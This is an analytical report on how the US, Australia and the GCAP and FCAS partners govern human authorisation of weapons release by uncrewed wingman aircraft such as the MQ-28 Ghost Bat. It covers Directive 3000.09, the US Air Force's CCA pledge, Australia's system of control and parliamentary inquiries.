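# Human control over weapons release in allied uncrewed wingman programmes: the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, GCAP and FCAS

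## What an uncrewed wingman does and where a person can decide

An uncrewed wingman is a pilotless jet that flies missions with crewed aircraft. It can carry sensors ahead of a fighter and send back their data, or carry extra missiles and bombs. Air forces can risk it where they would not risk a crew. They also hope wingmen will cost much less than fighters, so that they can put more aircraft into a fight. The United States and Australia call them collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the Royal Air Force calls them autonomous collaborative platforms, and France, Germany and Spain call them remote carriers.

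An older armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a pilot on the ground who flies it over a satellite link. A wingman largely flies itself. Someone in a fighter, in a command aircraft or at a ground station gives it a task and software works out the route, so one person can direct several aircraft at once. Governments must also decide how much of an attack the software may carry out. Seven governments (Australia, Britain, Italy, Japan, France, Germany and Spain) have planned armed wingmen in or around three programmes, and they have not all made the same decision.

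### The three programmes

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat has already released weapons in tests. Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed it with the Royal Australian Air Force to work alongside fighters and the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft in battle. *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) lists 18 aircraft under Australian contract: eight Block 1 test aircraft, nine of Block 2, and the first Block 3, the combat-capable version with internal weapons bays. An MQ-28 fired an air-to-air missile in December 2025. Around 1 December 2026, Boeing announced that one had also dropped a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, a guided glide bomb, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California.

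The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain, Italy and Japan announced in 2022, is developing a crewed fighter. The fighter is to replace the Eurofighter Typhoon in Britain and Italy and the Mitsubishi F-2 in Japan, and the partners hope to have it in service in 2035. According to Boursorama's *Avion de combat* (2026), they put another £4.6 billion into its development in the summer of 2026. The wingmen are outside the joint programme. RUSI's *Unlocking Sixth-Gen Air Power*, a commentary from the spring of 2024, places Britain's in the country's national combat air programme, of which the GCAP fighter is one component, and raises the possibility that Japan will look to the American CCA effort for its own. The partners may therefore fly the same fighter with different wingmen.

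The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) had the widest scope. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a crewed fighter, remote carriers to fly with it, and a "combat cloud", a network for passing data among aircraft and drones. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026) lists seven parts, with Dassault Aviation of France leading the fighter and Airbus in Germany leading the remote carriers and the cloud. In June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave up the joint fighter. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported that they had concluded at a summit in Montenegro that the months-long deadlock would not end.

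It is uncertain how much of FCAS will survive. A German official told AFP that its core would continue as a European system, a "nervous system" for aircraft and drones, according to Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*. On 17 July the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) announced that the two countries would define a "European collaborative combat standard" so that fighters, CCAs and remote carriers could work together. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) treats this as an attempt to preserve the combat cloud. The declaration does not mention the combat cloud or FCAS by name, and Spain is not a party to it. Its passage on the standard covers open architecture, shared interfaces and information exchange, but contains no rule on who may authorise an attack. Macron insisted the same day that cooperation went on for "everything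 else", according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). Archambault thinks such talk "illusory", because work had largely stopped by June and any continuation would need new objectives and possibly new teams. His scepticism seems justified for now, because a promise to define a standard is a long way from a working network, let alone a remote carrier.

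Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, blames the fighter's failure on years of quarrels between Airbus and Dassault over leadership and intellectual property. Dassault wanted the lead and, according to reports that the company denies, 80 percent of the work. The French and German air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. Archambault adds that Germany and Spain cared more about stealth. In September 2025, eight years after the launch, Dassault's chief executive told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not agreed even on the aircraft's size.

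UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies in November and cleared the governments. That explanation is convenient for a minister, and Archambault's account casts doubt on it, since companies can hardly settle on a design while their customers disagree about what it is for. None of these accounts addresses human control over weapons release, so the collapse is not evidence that the partners agreed or disagreed about it. Rinke mentions wrangling over "control", but he means control of the programme. Germany is now weighing entry into GCAP against an Airbus-led project, and AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026) gives the end of March 2027 as the minister's target for a decision.

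### The steps of an engagement

Between a blip on a sensor and an explosion lie several separate tasks. In an air engagement they run roughly as follows.

1. Detect. A radar or an infrared sensor registers an object. Software has done this for decades.
2. Track. Software joins successive detections into a track with a position, a height and a speed, and may merge data from several aircraft.
3. Identify. A person or software judges whether the track is hostile, friendly or civilian. The evidence may include a coded reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, the shape of the radar return, the flight path and intelligence reports.
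4. Choose the target. A person or software picks which hostile track to attack, and with which aircraft and weapon.
5. Authorise. A person gives permission to attack, either for one target or for a defined set of targets. This is the engagement authorisation, and it belongs to a person by definition: software cannot take it over, but a designer can leave it out.
6. Release. The missile or bomb leaves the aircraft. A person may press the button, or software may pick the moment once it has permission.
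7. Guide. The weapon steers to its target. An AIM-120 air-to-air missile can take updates over a data link before its own radar takes over; a Small Diameter Bomb of the type in the MQ-28 test flies to coordinates. A person can seldom call either of them back.

Real engagements need not follow that order. A commander can authorise attacks on every aircraft of a certain type in a certain area before any sensor has found one, and then identification and the choice of target come after the last human decision. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A system can therefore detect, track and even propose an identity by itself and still fall outside the definition, provided that a person picks or approves the target.

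Even so, identification may matter as much as authorisation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning Royal Air Force Tornado as a hostile missile. The soldiers at the console had very little time and relied on that classification when they decided to fire, killing both British airmen.

The wingman makes that difficulty worse because the person who approves may be busy with something else. RUSI notes that the plans for the GCAP fighter include no two-seat version, that the amount of information reaching the pilot may force a machine to do much of the flying, and that nobody has yet settled how many other aircraft one pilot can control. A lone pilot who must also judge targets for several wingmen will rely on what the software proposes. Moving the decision to a command aircraft or a ground station reduces the pilot's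 workload, but the decision then depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam.

### In the loop, on the loop, and delegation within bounds

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. In the MQ-28's bomb test, for example, the aircraft flew to a release position, then dropped the bomb only after an operator at a ground control station authorised the engagement.

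With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It searches, tracks and fires without waiting for a sailor, who can still switch it off. It needs to act quickly because a missile skimming the sea may leave only seconds to respond. That shortage of time is also the weakness, because the power to stop the gun is of little use if the sailor cannot understand what is happening before it fires.

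Delegation within set bounds means that a person fixes the limits in advance (a type of target, an area, a period) and software chooses within them. Israel's Harpy already works this way. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it loiters until it detects a radar signal of a kind stored in its memory, then dives onto the source. The operators have decided to attack enemy radars in that area, but they may not know which one the Harpy will hit, or when. A wingman could similarly be permitted to shoot at any bomber of a stated type inside a marked block of airspace for the next ten minutes. A person can supervise the software's choices while the link holds, and delegation can continue without supervision if the link fails.

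Sources don't always apply these labels in the same way. Joyce, a member of the Australian Defence Force, describes the MQ-28 as a "human-on-the-loop" system in his essay *Beyond the Buzzwords*, but also writes that the aircraft cannot make lethal decisions independently. According to New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*, Boeing emphasised that a human stayed in the loop throughout and that the aircraft could not release its weapon without authorisation. Joyce is probably describing the whole mission, in which a commander oversees an aircraft that mostly runs itself, while Boeing is describing the weapon release. Both labels can fit the same aircraft if a person supervises its flight but must authorise any weapon release.

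### Flying alone and attacking alone

Companies and journalists often blur that difference. New Atlas described the Ghost Bat "autonomously dropping" its bomb in the same article that reported the operator's authorisation. According to Newdick and Rogoway, the aircraft's autonomous actions were flying to a suitable release point while reducing its exposure to simulated threats, and later landing. Boeing has not disclosed the type of target or the conditions of release. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time* points out that the company also did not say whether the bomb hit, so New Atlas's "on target" goes further than Boeing did. These reports also don't establish who chose the target. Because the bomb flies to coordinates, a person could plausibly have supplied them beforehand, but that is an inference.

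A system can have autonomy in flying without autonomy in attacking, or the reverse. A Reaper has little of either. The MQ-28, in this test, had a good deal of autonomy in flight but no authority to release a weapon by itself. The Phalanx does not fly, but in automatic mode it picks its target and shoots. Joyce's forecast that fully autonomous combat aircraft are a matter for the 2040s is therefore less reassuring. He is probably right that an aircraft able to plan and fight a whole mission alone is hard to build, though he bases the date partly on how long self-driving cars took. But software that picks targets from a short list of types within a set area can be far less capable. An air force could give such software to a wingman well before it had anything Joyce would call full autonomy, so the present limit on the MQ-28 is at least as much a choice about permission as a limit of technology.

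### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict applies to these aircraft as it does to any weapon. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These rules require judgments, but no article expressly requires a person to approve each shot. The more time passes between authorisation and release, the more likely it is that the facts behind those judgments have changed.

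Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All seven governments in the three programmes have joined the protocol. The United States has not, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Each state carries out its own weapons review, no international body checks the result, and the protocol does not require publication. Two partners could therefore review the same aircraft and reach different conclusions. Software makes reviews harder because an update can change how a system recognises targets afterwards.

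Governments are discussing possible new rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject since 2017. The convention operates by consensus, so a single state can block what most others want. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 95 countries supported a treaty, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported by the Turkish outlet Anews. The conference agreed only that the experts should continue through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form an instrument should take.

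## The United States: a directive that requires judgment and an air force that promises a human decision

While the UN talks continue, each government writes its own rules on autonomy in weapons. The American rules are useful for comparison because they are public and detailed, and because the US Air Force is already firing missiles from wingmen. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the whole Department of Defense and requires human judgment, but does not specify when a person must exercise it. The Air Force has made a stricter promise that a person will always decide whether its wingmen release a weapon.

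### The wording and the definitions

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the 2023 text. Its central sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment hours earlier by delegating within set bounds. The weapon must then complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

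The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets by itself. A human-on-the-loop system, which a supervisor can stop, still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may detect, track and identify targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire.

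In the directive, a specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a type of aircraft. A pilot who orders a wingman to attack four fighters approaching from the north has selected the targets, so the wingman remains semi-autonomous even if its software times every shot. If the pilot instead orders it to attack any bomber of a given type inside a block of airspace, the software selects the targets and the wingman is an autonomous weapon.

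One definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend. A wingman would therefore seem to meet both if its software could pick targets but the Air Force meant to use it only against targets picked by a pilot. In July 2026 Just Security pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field.

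### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass two reviews, rather than banning them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The first review covers whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within limits of time and place, and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. By the second review, tests under realistic conditions must have confirmed that the weapon meets these requirements, and operators must have training and controls that they can readily understand. Both stages include a legal review. If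 a substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets takes a weapon outside its earlier approval, the process starts again.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He added that it does not cover the science and technology phase, meaning laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. The Air Force's CCA programme was still in that phase.

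Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel;
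- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. The third matters more for wingmen. It does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, so the Air Force could let a wingman defend itself under supervision without asking the three officials. It is unclear how far this exemption extends. Shooting down an incoming missile surely counts, but shooting at a crewed fighter that is about to launch one is a harder case, because the target is a machine with people inside. The directive relies on the department's dictionary to define "materiel" and has no separate provision for crewed aircraft.

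The following table applies these rules to some orders that a pilot might give. The examples are illustrations, not official rulings.

| Order to the wingman | What the software does | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft | Flies to a firing position and times the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack this flight of four aircraft | Ranks the four and times each shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
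| Attack any bomber of this type in this area for ten minutes | Finds and selects the bombers | Autonomous, even if a person can stop it | Yes |
| Defend yourself against incoming missiles while a person supervises | Selects the missiles and shoots at them | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

The answers in the first two rows hold only if the aircraft has no autonomous mode for other missions. A wingman that also has such a mode needs approval. But any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

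### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the text of 25 January 2023 is the latest public version and the one to cite. The department may have revised the directive without publishing the new text, as it had done with a related document only months before.

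That document was the joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to attack. The department approved a new edition in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war and the progress of adversaries could force American commanders to adopt completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them.

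A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may well be present practice, but the directive does not require it. The new doctrine is evidence of what American planners expect in the future, but it does not amend the directive. An autonomous weapon of the kind envisaged in the new chapter would still need senior approval unless it was exempt or received a waiver.

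### The case for a flexible standard

American officials have left "appropriate" open on purpose. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks they called it a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within the weapon. A sailor who had to approve every shot from a Phalanx gun might lose the ship, whereas a pilot attacking a building in a town may have time to look again. The officials also argued that judgment doesn't require manual control, since a person can decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon without steering it or approving its last step. Trump's memorandum says that AI can also reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, and that competitors are already using autonomous technology with less regard for human oversight.

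Critics object that a standard nobody has defined can justify almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged the value of the reference to human judgment but called the new directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the old one. The Arms Control Association observed that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained. This was almost certainly deliberate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted in its annotated copy of the directive that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, and that changing it would have been very significant.

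Defenders of the directive can reply that officials give the phrase its meaning when they review a weapon. They look at limits of time and place, the risk to bystanders, the operator's display and test results. A wingman that could roam without limits, or whose operator could not tell what it was doing, ought to fail. This is a fair answer to the charge that the standard is empty, and a rule about a single button press would miss much of what the reviewers examine. It is less convincing as a reply to the complaint that outsiders cannot tell what the standard permits. Nine months after the 2023 text took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of autonomous weapons. The department could publish a few examples of what it had approved or refused and still keep the standard flexible.

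The directive binds the Department of Defense but not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic noted. Its definitions may also suit a single weapon better than a network. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a whole kill chain, the sequence from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. The proposal is attractive for wingmen because the software that identifies a target may run in one aircraft while another carries the missile.

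### The Air Force's promise

The Air Force made its stricter commitment in 2026, when it announced the first live-fire test of the YFQ-44A, a wingman built by the American company Anduril. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a test in stages. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could see how it handled. They then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. Finally, the aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The target presumably existed only as data, so the firing could show that the launch and data link worked, but little about whether anyone could tell an enemy from a friend in a crowded sky.

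In the same statement, the Air Force declared that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. The directive, however, would allow the Air Force to seek approval for a wingman that selected and attacked its own targets.

General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes for the department, described the test differently. He said it had shown that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent with the promise if the pilot selects a target and orders the attack, and the parameters govern only how the aircraft carries it out. But if the parameters are a type of target and an area, the software makes the final choice, and the promise is broken in substance even though a pilot set the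 limits. The Air Force did not define the parameters. It did describe its future wingmen as "semi-autonomous", which supports the first reading if it used the word as the directive does. Wingmen in that category would also not need the senior review.

The air force may find "at all times" the hardest part of its promise to keep. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the wingman must not fire, even when it has a good track on an enemy aircraft. Commanders who want wingmen specifically for use under jamming will have a reason to ask for an exception.

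### Which is easier to change

The Air Force's promise is easier to change than the directive. It appears in a press statement that cites no regulation and sets out no procedure for exceptions. The Air Force may have written the same limit into contracts or operating rules, but it has not pointed to any. To change the directive, the department must reissue a formal policy that applies to all the services. That is harder, though not very hard, because the directive is not a statute and Congress need not vote on a new version. Trump ordered an update in one sentence of his memorandum.

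If the Air Force dropped its promise of a human decision, autonomous use of the wingman would no longer be ruled out, but the directive would still restrict it. A commander could not simply start using a semi-autonomous wingman as an autonomous one. The Air Force would first need senior approval or a waiver, except for the kinds of supervised defence that the directive exempts.

The Pentagon's record on its other AI commitments is a reason not to rely on stated principles alone. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously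 after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, stressed that the document was a memo and "not a department instruction". The survey shows that programmes can follow a principle unevenly when it is not a binding instruction. The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so it does not show that the Air Force will break its promise of a human decision.

A reorganisation could test the promise sooner. In September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' separate drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and that its planners want it to have powers like those of a military service. Whether it will have any authority over the Air Force's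 wingmen is unknown. If it does, the directive will apply to it from the start, as to every part of the department, but its commander will have to decide whether to repeat the Air Force's promise.

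## Australia: control through a chain of safeguards

Australia has made no public promise like the US Air Force's that a person will decide every weapons release. Its government argues that people control a weapon at many points, from the decision to buy it to the review after a strike, and that firing is only one of them. On this view, a person does not have to approve every shot if the earlier controls are good enough. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are good enough for an armed MQ-28, because Australia has published the general scheme but not how it applies to the aircraft.

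### The system of control

Australia took this argument to the UN talks. In 2018 its Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva wrote in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons was premature because states had no agreed definition of them, and asked for more attention to how modern militaries exercise control. Australia followed this in 2019 with a working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appears in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*.

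Australia's system of control has nine stages, according to Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Sanders, a lawyer who spent decades in the Australian Army, compares it with the controls on an ordinary rifle. A soldier's decision to fire follows many other human decisions. By then, the government has chosen to buy the rifle, testers have checked how it performs, lawyers have confirmed that its use is lawful, the soldier has learned its limits, and commanders have set conditions on when to shoot.

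The nine stages fall into seven broad layers, and an invented example shows what each should prevent. Suppose that Australia wanted software that let a wingman recognise and attack enemy bombers. In the first layer, law and policy, ministers decide what the armed forces may acquire and for what purpose, so that nobody spends years on a weapon that Australia could not lawfully use. In the second, designers build in limits. They might program the wingman never to fire at an aircraft that transmits a civilian code, which would guard against a foreseeable mistake that an operator may have no time to catch. In the third, engineers test whether the software works as intended, and lawyers use the results in the weapons review, which should keep an unlawful weapon out of service. If the tests showed that the software confused bombers with airliners seen from behind, the lawyers might approve it only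 for areas without civilian traffic.

Training should stop operators from trusting the software where it is weak, so they would have to learn about the airliner problem. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use weapons, would confine attacks to a closed block of airspace. They should prevent an approved weapon from being used in a setting its reviewers never approved. The commander then decides on the day whether to use the wingman, based on facts that nobody could have known when writing the rules, and can refuse if an airliner has strayed off course. After the mission, reviewers compare what happened with what the testers and lawyers had assumed, and send their findings back to the earlier stages to prevent the same error from happening again.

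The best reason to look beyond the decision to fire is that earlier decisions often determine whom a weapon kills. An operator with a few seconds to approve a shot cannot check how engineers tested the software. Better testing or stricter firing rules might have saved the British Tornado in 2003, while a second approval based on the same wrong classification might not have.

Sanders writes that, with suitable design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without any human intervention after the decision to deploy it. This is her account of what the concept permits, and it does not show that Australia plans such a weapon. She adds that software may be unable to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, because the military value of a strike changes with the situation, time and place. Programmers or commanders would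 then have to rely on an earlier control, barring the weapon in advance from strikes that required such a judgment.

### The AI policy of March 2026

Australia had not published its principles for military AI when Sanders wrote in April 2024. The Australian Department of Defence published them two years later in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which applies to the department and the armed forces at every stage from research to disposal. All use of AI must be lawful, follow principles that include accountability, reliability and explainability, and have controls in proportion to its risks. The department describes those controls as layers of policies, processes, training and procedures, which is a shorter version of the idea in the 2019 paper.

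Each stage of a system's life has an Accountable Officer, a specific official who is accountable for the system. That officer must document the system's risks, limits and controls and explain them to the next officer before handing it over. The officer may delegate authority but remains accountable, and "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology".

The policy contains no rule on weapons release and does not require a person to choose a target or approve a shot. The nearest general statement is that "human judgement and accountability is central to lawful, legitimate and responsible use of AI". A short passage on weapon systems tells staff to seek legal advice as early as possible and find out when an Article 36 review is necessary.

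How much a person must do depends on the control model, the department's term for how work is divided between users and machines. Its examples, which it does not rank, include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, teams of humans and machines, and teams of machines. The Accountable Officer must apply whichever model suits the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, and ensure that users are appropriately trained. The policy therefore allows an officer to require approval of every shot from one weapon but only supervision of another. The Australian policy has no equivalent of the senior review in the American directive, though the department's internal orders may include one.

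The policy does not mention the MQ-28, and Australia does not appear to have published any other rule on who may release the aircraft's weapons. Its wider targeting doctrine has a similar gap, according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The article describes a hypothetical commander with ninety seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's AI, who must ask a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Published doctrine does not answer that question. The article also says that Australia has not chosen among the American, British and NATO wordings on human judgment, and that in practice its commanders follow whichever standard a partner has built into the tool. This is one contributor's account, and it concerns targeting software. Australia should have more freedom with an aircraft developed at home, so the lack of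 a published rule for the MQ-28 is harder to attribute to allies.

Some critics have the opposite worry. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* calls the emphasis on risk the right foundation but questions how electronic warfare systems can meet the duties of traceability and accountability in practice.

### Two parliamentary inquiries

A subcommittee of the Australian parliament examined autonomous weapons during its inquiry into the defence department's annual report for 2022–23. The department told it that a "system of controls" applied to all its technologies, and that it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. The evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* shows that witnesses disagreed considerably about whether this was enough.

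The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a ban on lethal technology that could not work with an informed human in the loop, or whose design did not include human oversight. By "informed" it meant able to scrutinise the software's proposals and aware that people tend to defer to machines. It called Article 36 reviews a critical safeguard, but objected that they were secret and could not be enforced. It also argued that software could never judge proportionality, because it cannot understand the value of a human life, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon.

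Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, thought existing law was a sufficient foundation, though some rules might need to be interpreted afresh. He accepted that prosecutors might find no individual with the intent that a crime requires. He said the state would still be responsible because it had chosen to use the system.

The subcommittee sided with Liivoja, finding existing law, and Article 36 in particular, adequate for modern AI weapons. It strongly urged the department to keep meeting its review obligations. Its answer on responsibility is only partly satisfying, because state responsibility may give a victim's country a claim against Australia but does not help a commander decide beforehand what to permit. The subcommittee also did not address the commission's complaint about secrecy, since a duty to review weapons does not let anyone outside the department see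 how strict the reviews are.

The next inquiry, into the annual report for 2023–24, heard directly about the MQ-28. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the air force's head of capability, told a hearing on 19 November 2025 that the aircraft had made more than 100 flights. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* quotes him as calling it semi-autonomous and saying that "we always have a person in control of it", either at a ground station or in another aircraft.

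This is probably the closest any Australian officer has come in public to a rule for the MQ-28, but it is a weak basis for one. Hogan was describing how the aircraft moved and did not mention weapons, and he spoke about three weeks before the government announced the aircraft's first live missile shot. Australia also has no fixed definition of "semi-autonomous" comparable to the one in the American directive. The Australian Army's scale, which RAND Australia had described to the earlier inquiry, runs from remote operated through automatic and autonomic to autonomous, with no semi-autonomous level.

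RAND also told the second inquiry that the armed forces had revised their guide to weapons reviews and added a functional review for AI and uncrewed systems. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, asked for a dedicated defence policy on autonomous systems. The committee said it had received limited evidence of how the department ensured compliance with international policy, but said it was satisfied that the armed forces were complying. It recommended that the government ensure that regulation of autonomous systems was "fit for purpose" and had due regard for the law of armed conflict.

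The government could easily accept a recommendation this general, but it would be hard to enforce. The government does not appear to have published a response to the recommendation, or to the earlier inquiry's views on autonomous weapons. The AI policy of March 2026 partly meets what ASPI wanted, but it covers all kinds of AI and mentions the second inquiry only in a footnote on parliamentary oversight.

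### The decision to arm the Ghost Bat

In July 2024 a government source told the newspaper The Australian that the MQ-28 would carry no weapons and would do reconnaissance instead. For a few days it seemed that Australia might not need a rule on the aircraft's weapons. Nelson (2024), in *No weapons for the Ghost Bat as drone program shifts to recon*, gives two reasons from that report. Boeing had lost out in an American programme for autonomous combat jets, and an unarmed aircraft would face fewer hurdles because it would not require "rules of engagement" for weapons.

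The second reason is striking because rules of engagement are one of the safeguards Australia's argument depends on. It suggests that someone in government saw writing them for this aircraft as a burden worth avoiding. But the claim comes from a single anonymous source, and the lost American contract may well have mattered more.

The government soon made clear that it had not ruled out weapons. On 24 July the assistant defence minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, stressed the aircraft's reconnaissance role but said it could have an armed combat role and that "decisions will be made in the future". Kadidal's *Australia keeps options open on Ghost Bat* reports that when the magazine Janes asked for clarification, the department pointed it to remarks by the defence minister, Richard Marles, who thought talk about the aircraft's payloads might have caused a misunderstanding.

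The nearest thing to a public decision to arm the aircraft came on 9 December 2025, when Marles and the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, announced about A$1.4 billion to turn the MQ-28 into a "fully operational war fighting asset", including six operational Block 2 aircraft and the development of a Block 3 prototype. The announcement, the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), also confirmed the aircraft's first live missile shot but did not mention rules of engagement or who could authorise a shot. The air force will need such rules before it takes an armed MQ-28 into combat. Publishing them in full would be unusual, because an enemy could learn from them when Australian forces must hold their fire, but the government could state who must authorise an attack without revealing much.

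### Whether the chain needs a fixed limit

A chain of safeguards can hide the lack of a firm limit. At each stage someone asks whether a use of the weapon would be lawful and its risks acceptable, but no stage requires them to refuse to let software choose whom to kill. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged Australia to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons explicitly, and contrasted its present reluctance with its part in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, by the Australian campaign group SafeGround, welcomes domestic controls but also calls for new international rules. It quotes the member of parliament Andrew Leigh, who found the country's approach "somewhat opaque". *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, an article in The Strategist by a supporter of military AI, proposes that Australia name certain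 decisions it will not automate, much as the United States and China have affirmed that humans will keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

Sanders thinks the system of control is useful but sees two dangers. It largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so officials could adopt it without changing anything. It also spreads responsibility so widely that each person may assume someone else has dealt with the legal questions. The Accountable Officer is a reasonable answer to the second danger. The first will remain until the department sets pass-or-fail standards, such as how reliably software must identify a target before anyone may rely on it.

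The layers are also less independent than they appear. If testers in the invented case had missed the confusion between bombers and airliners, the lawyers, instructors and commanders would all have relied on the same false assurance.

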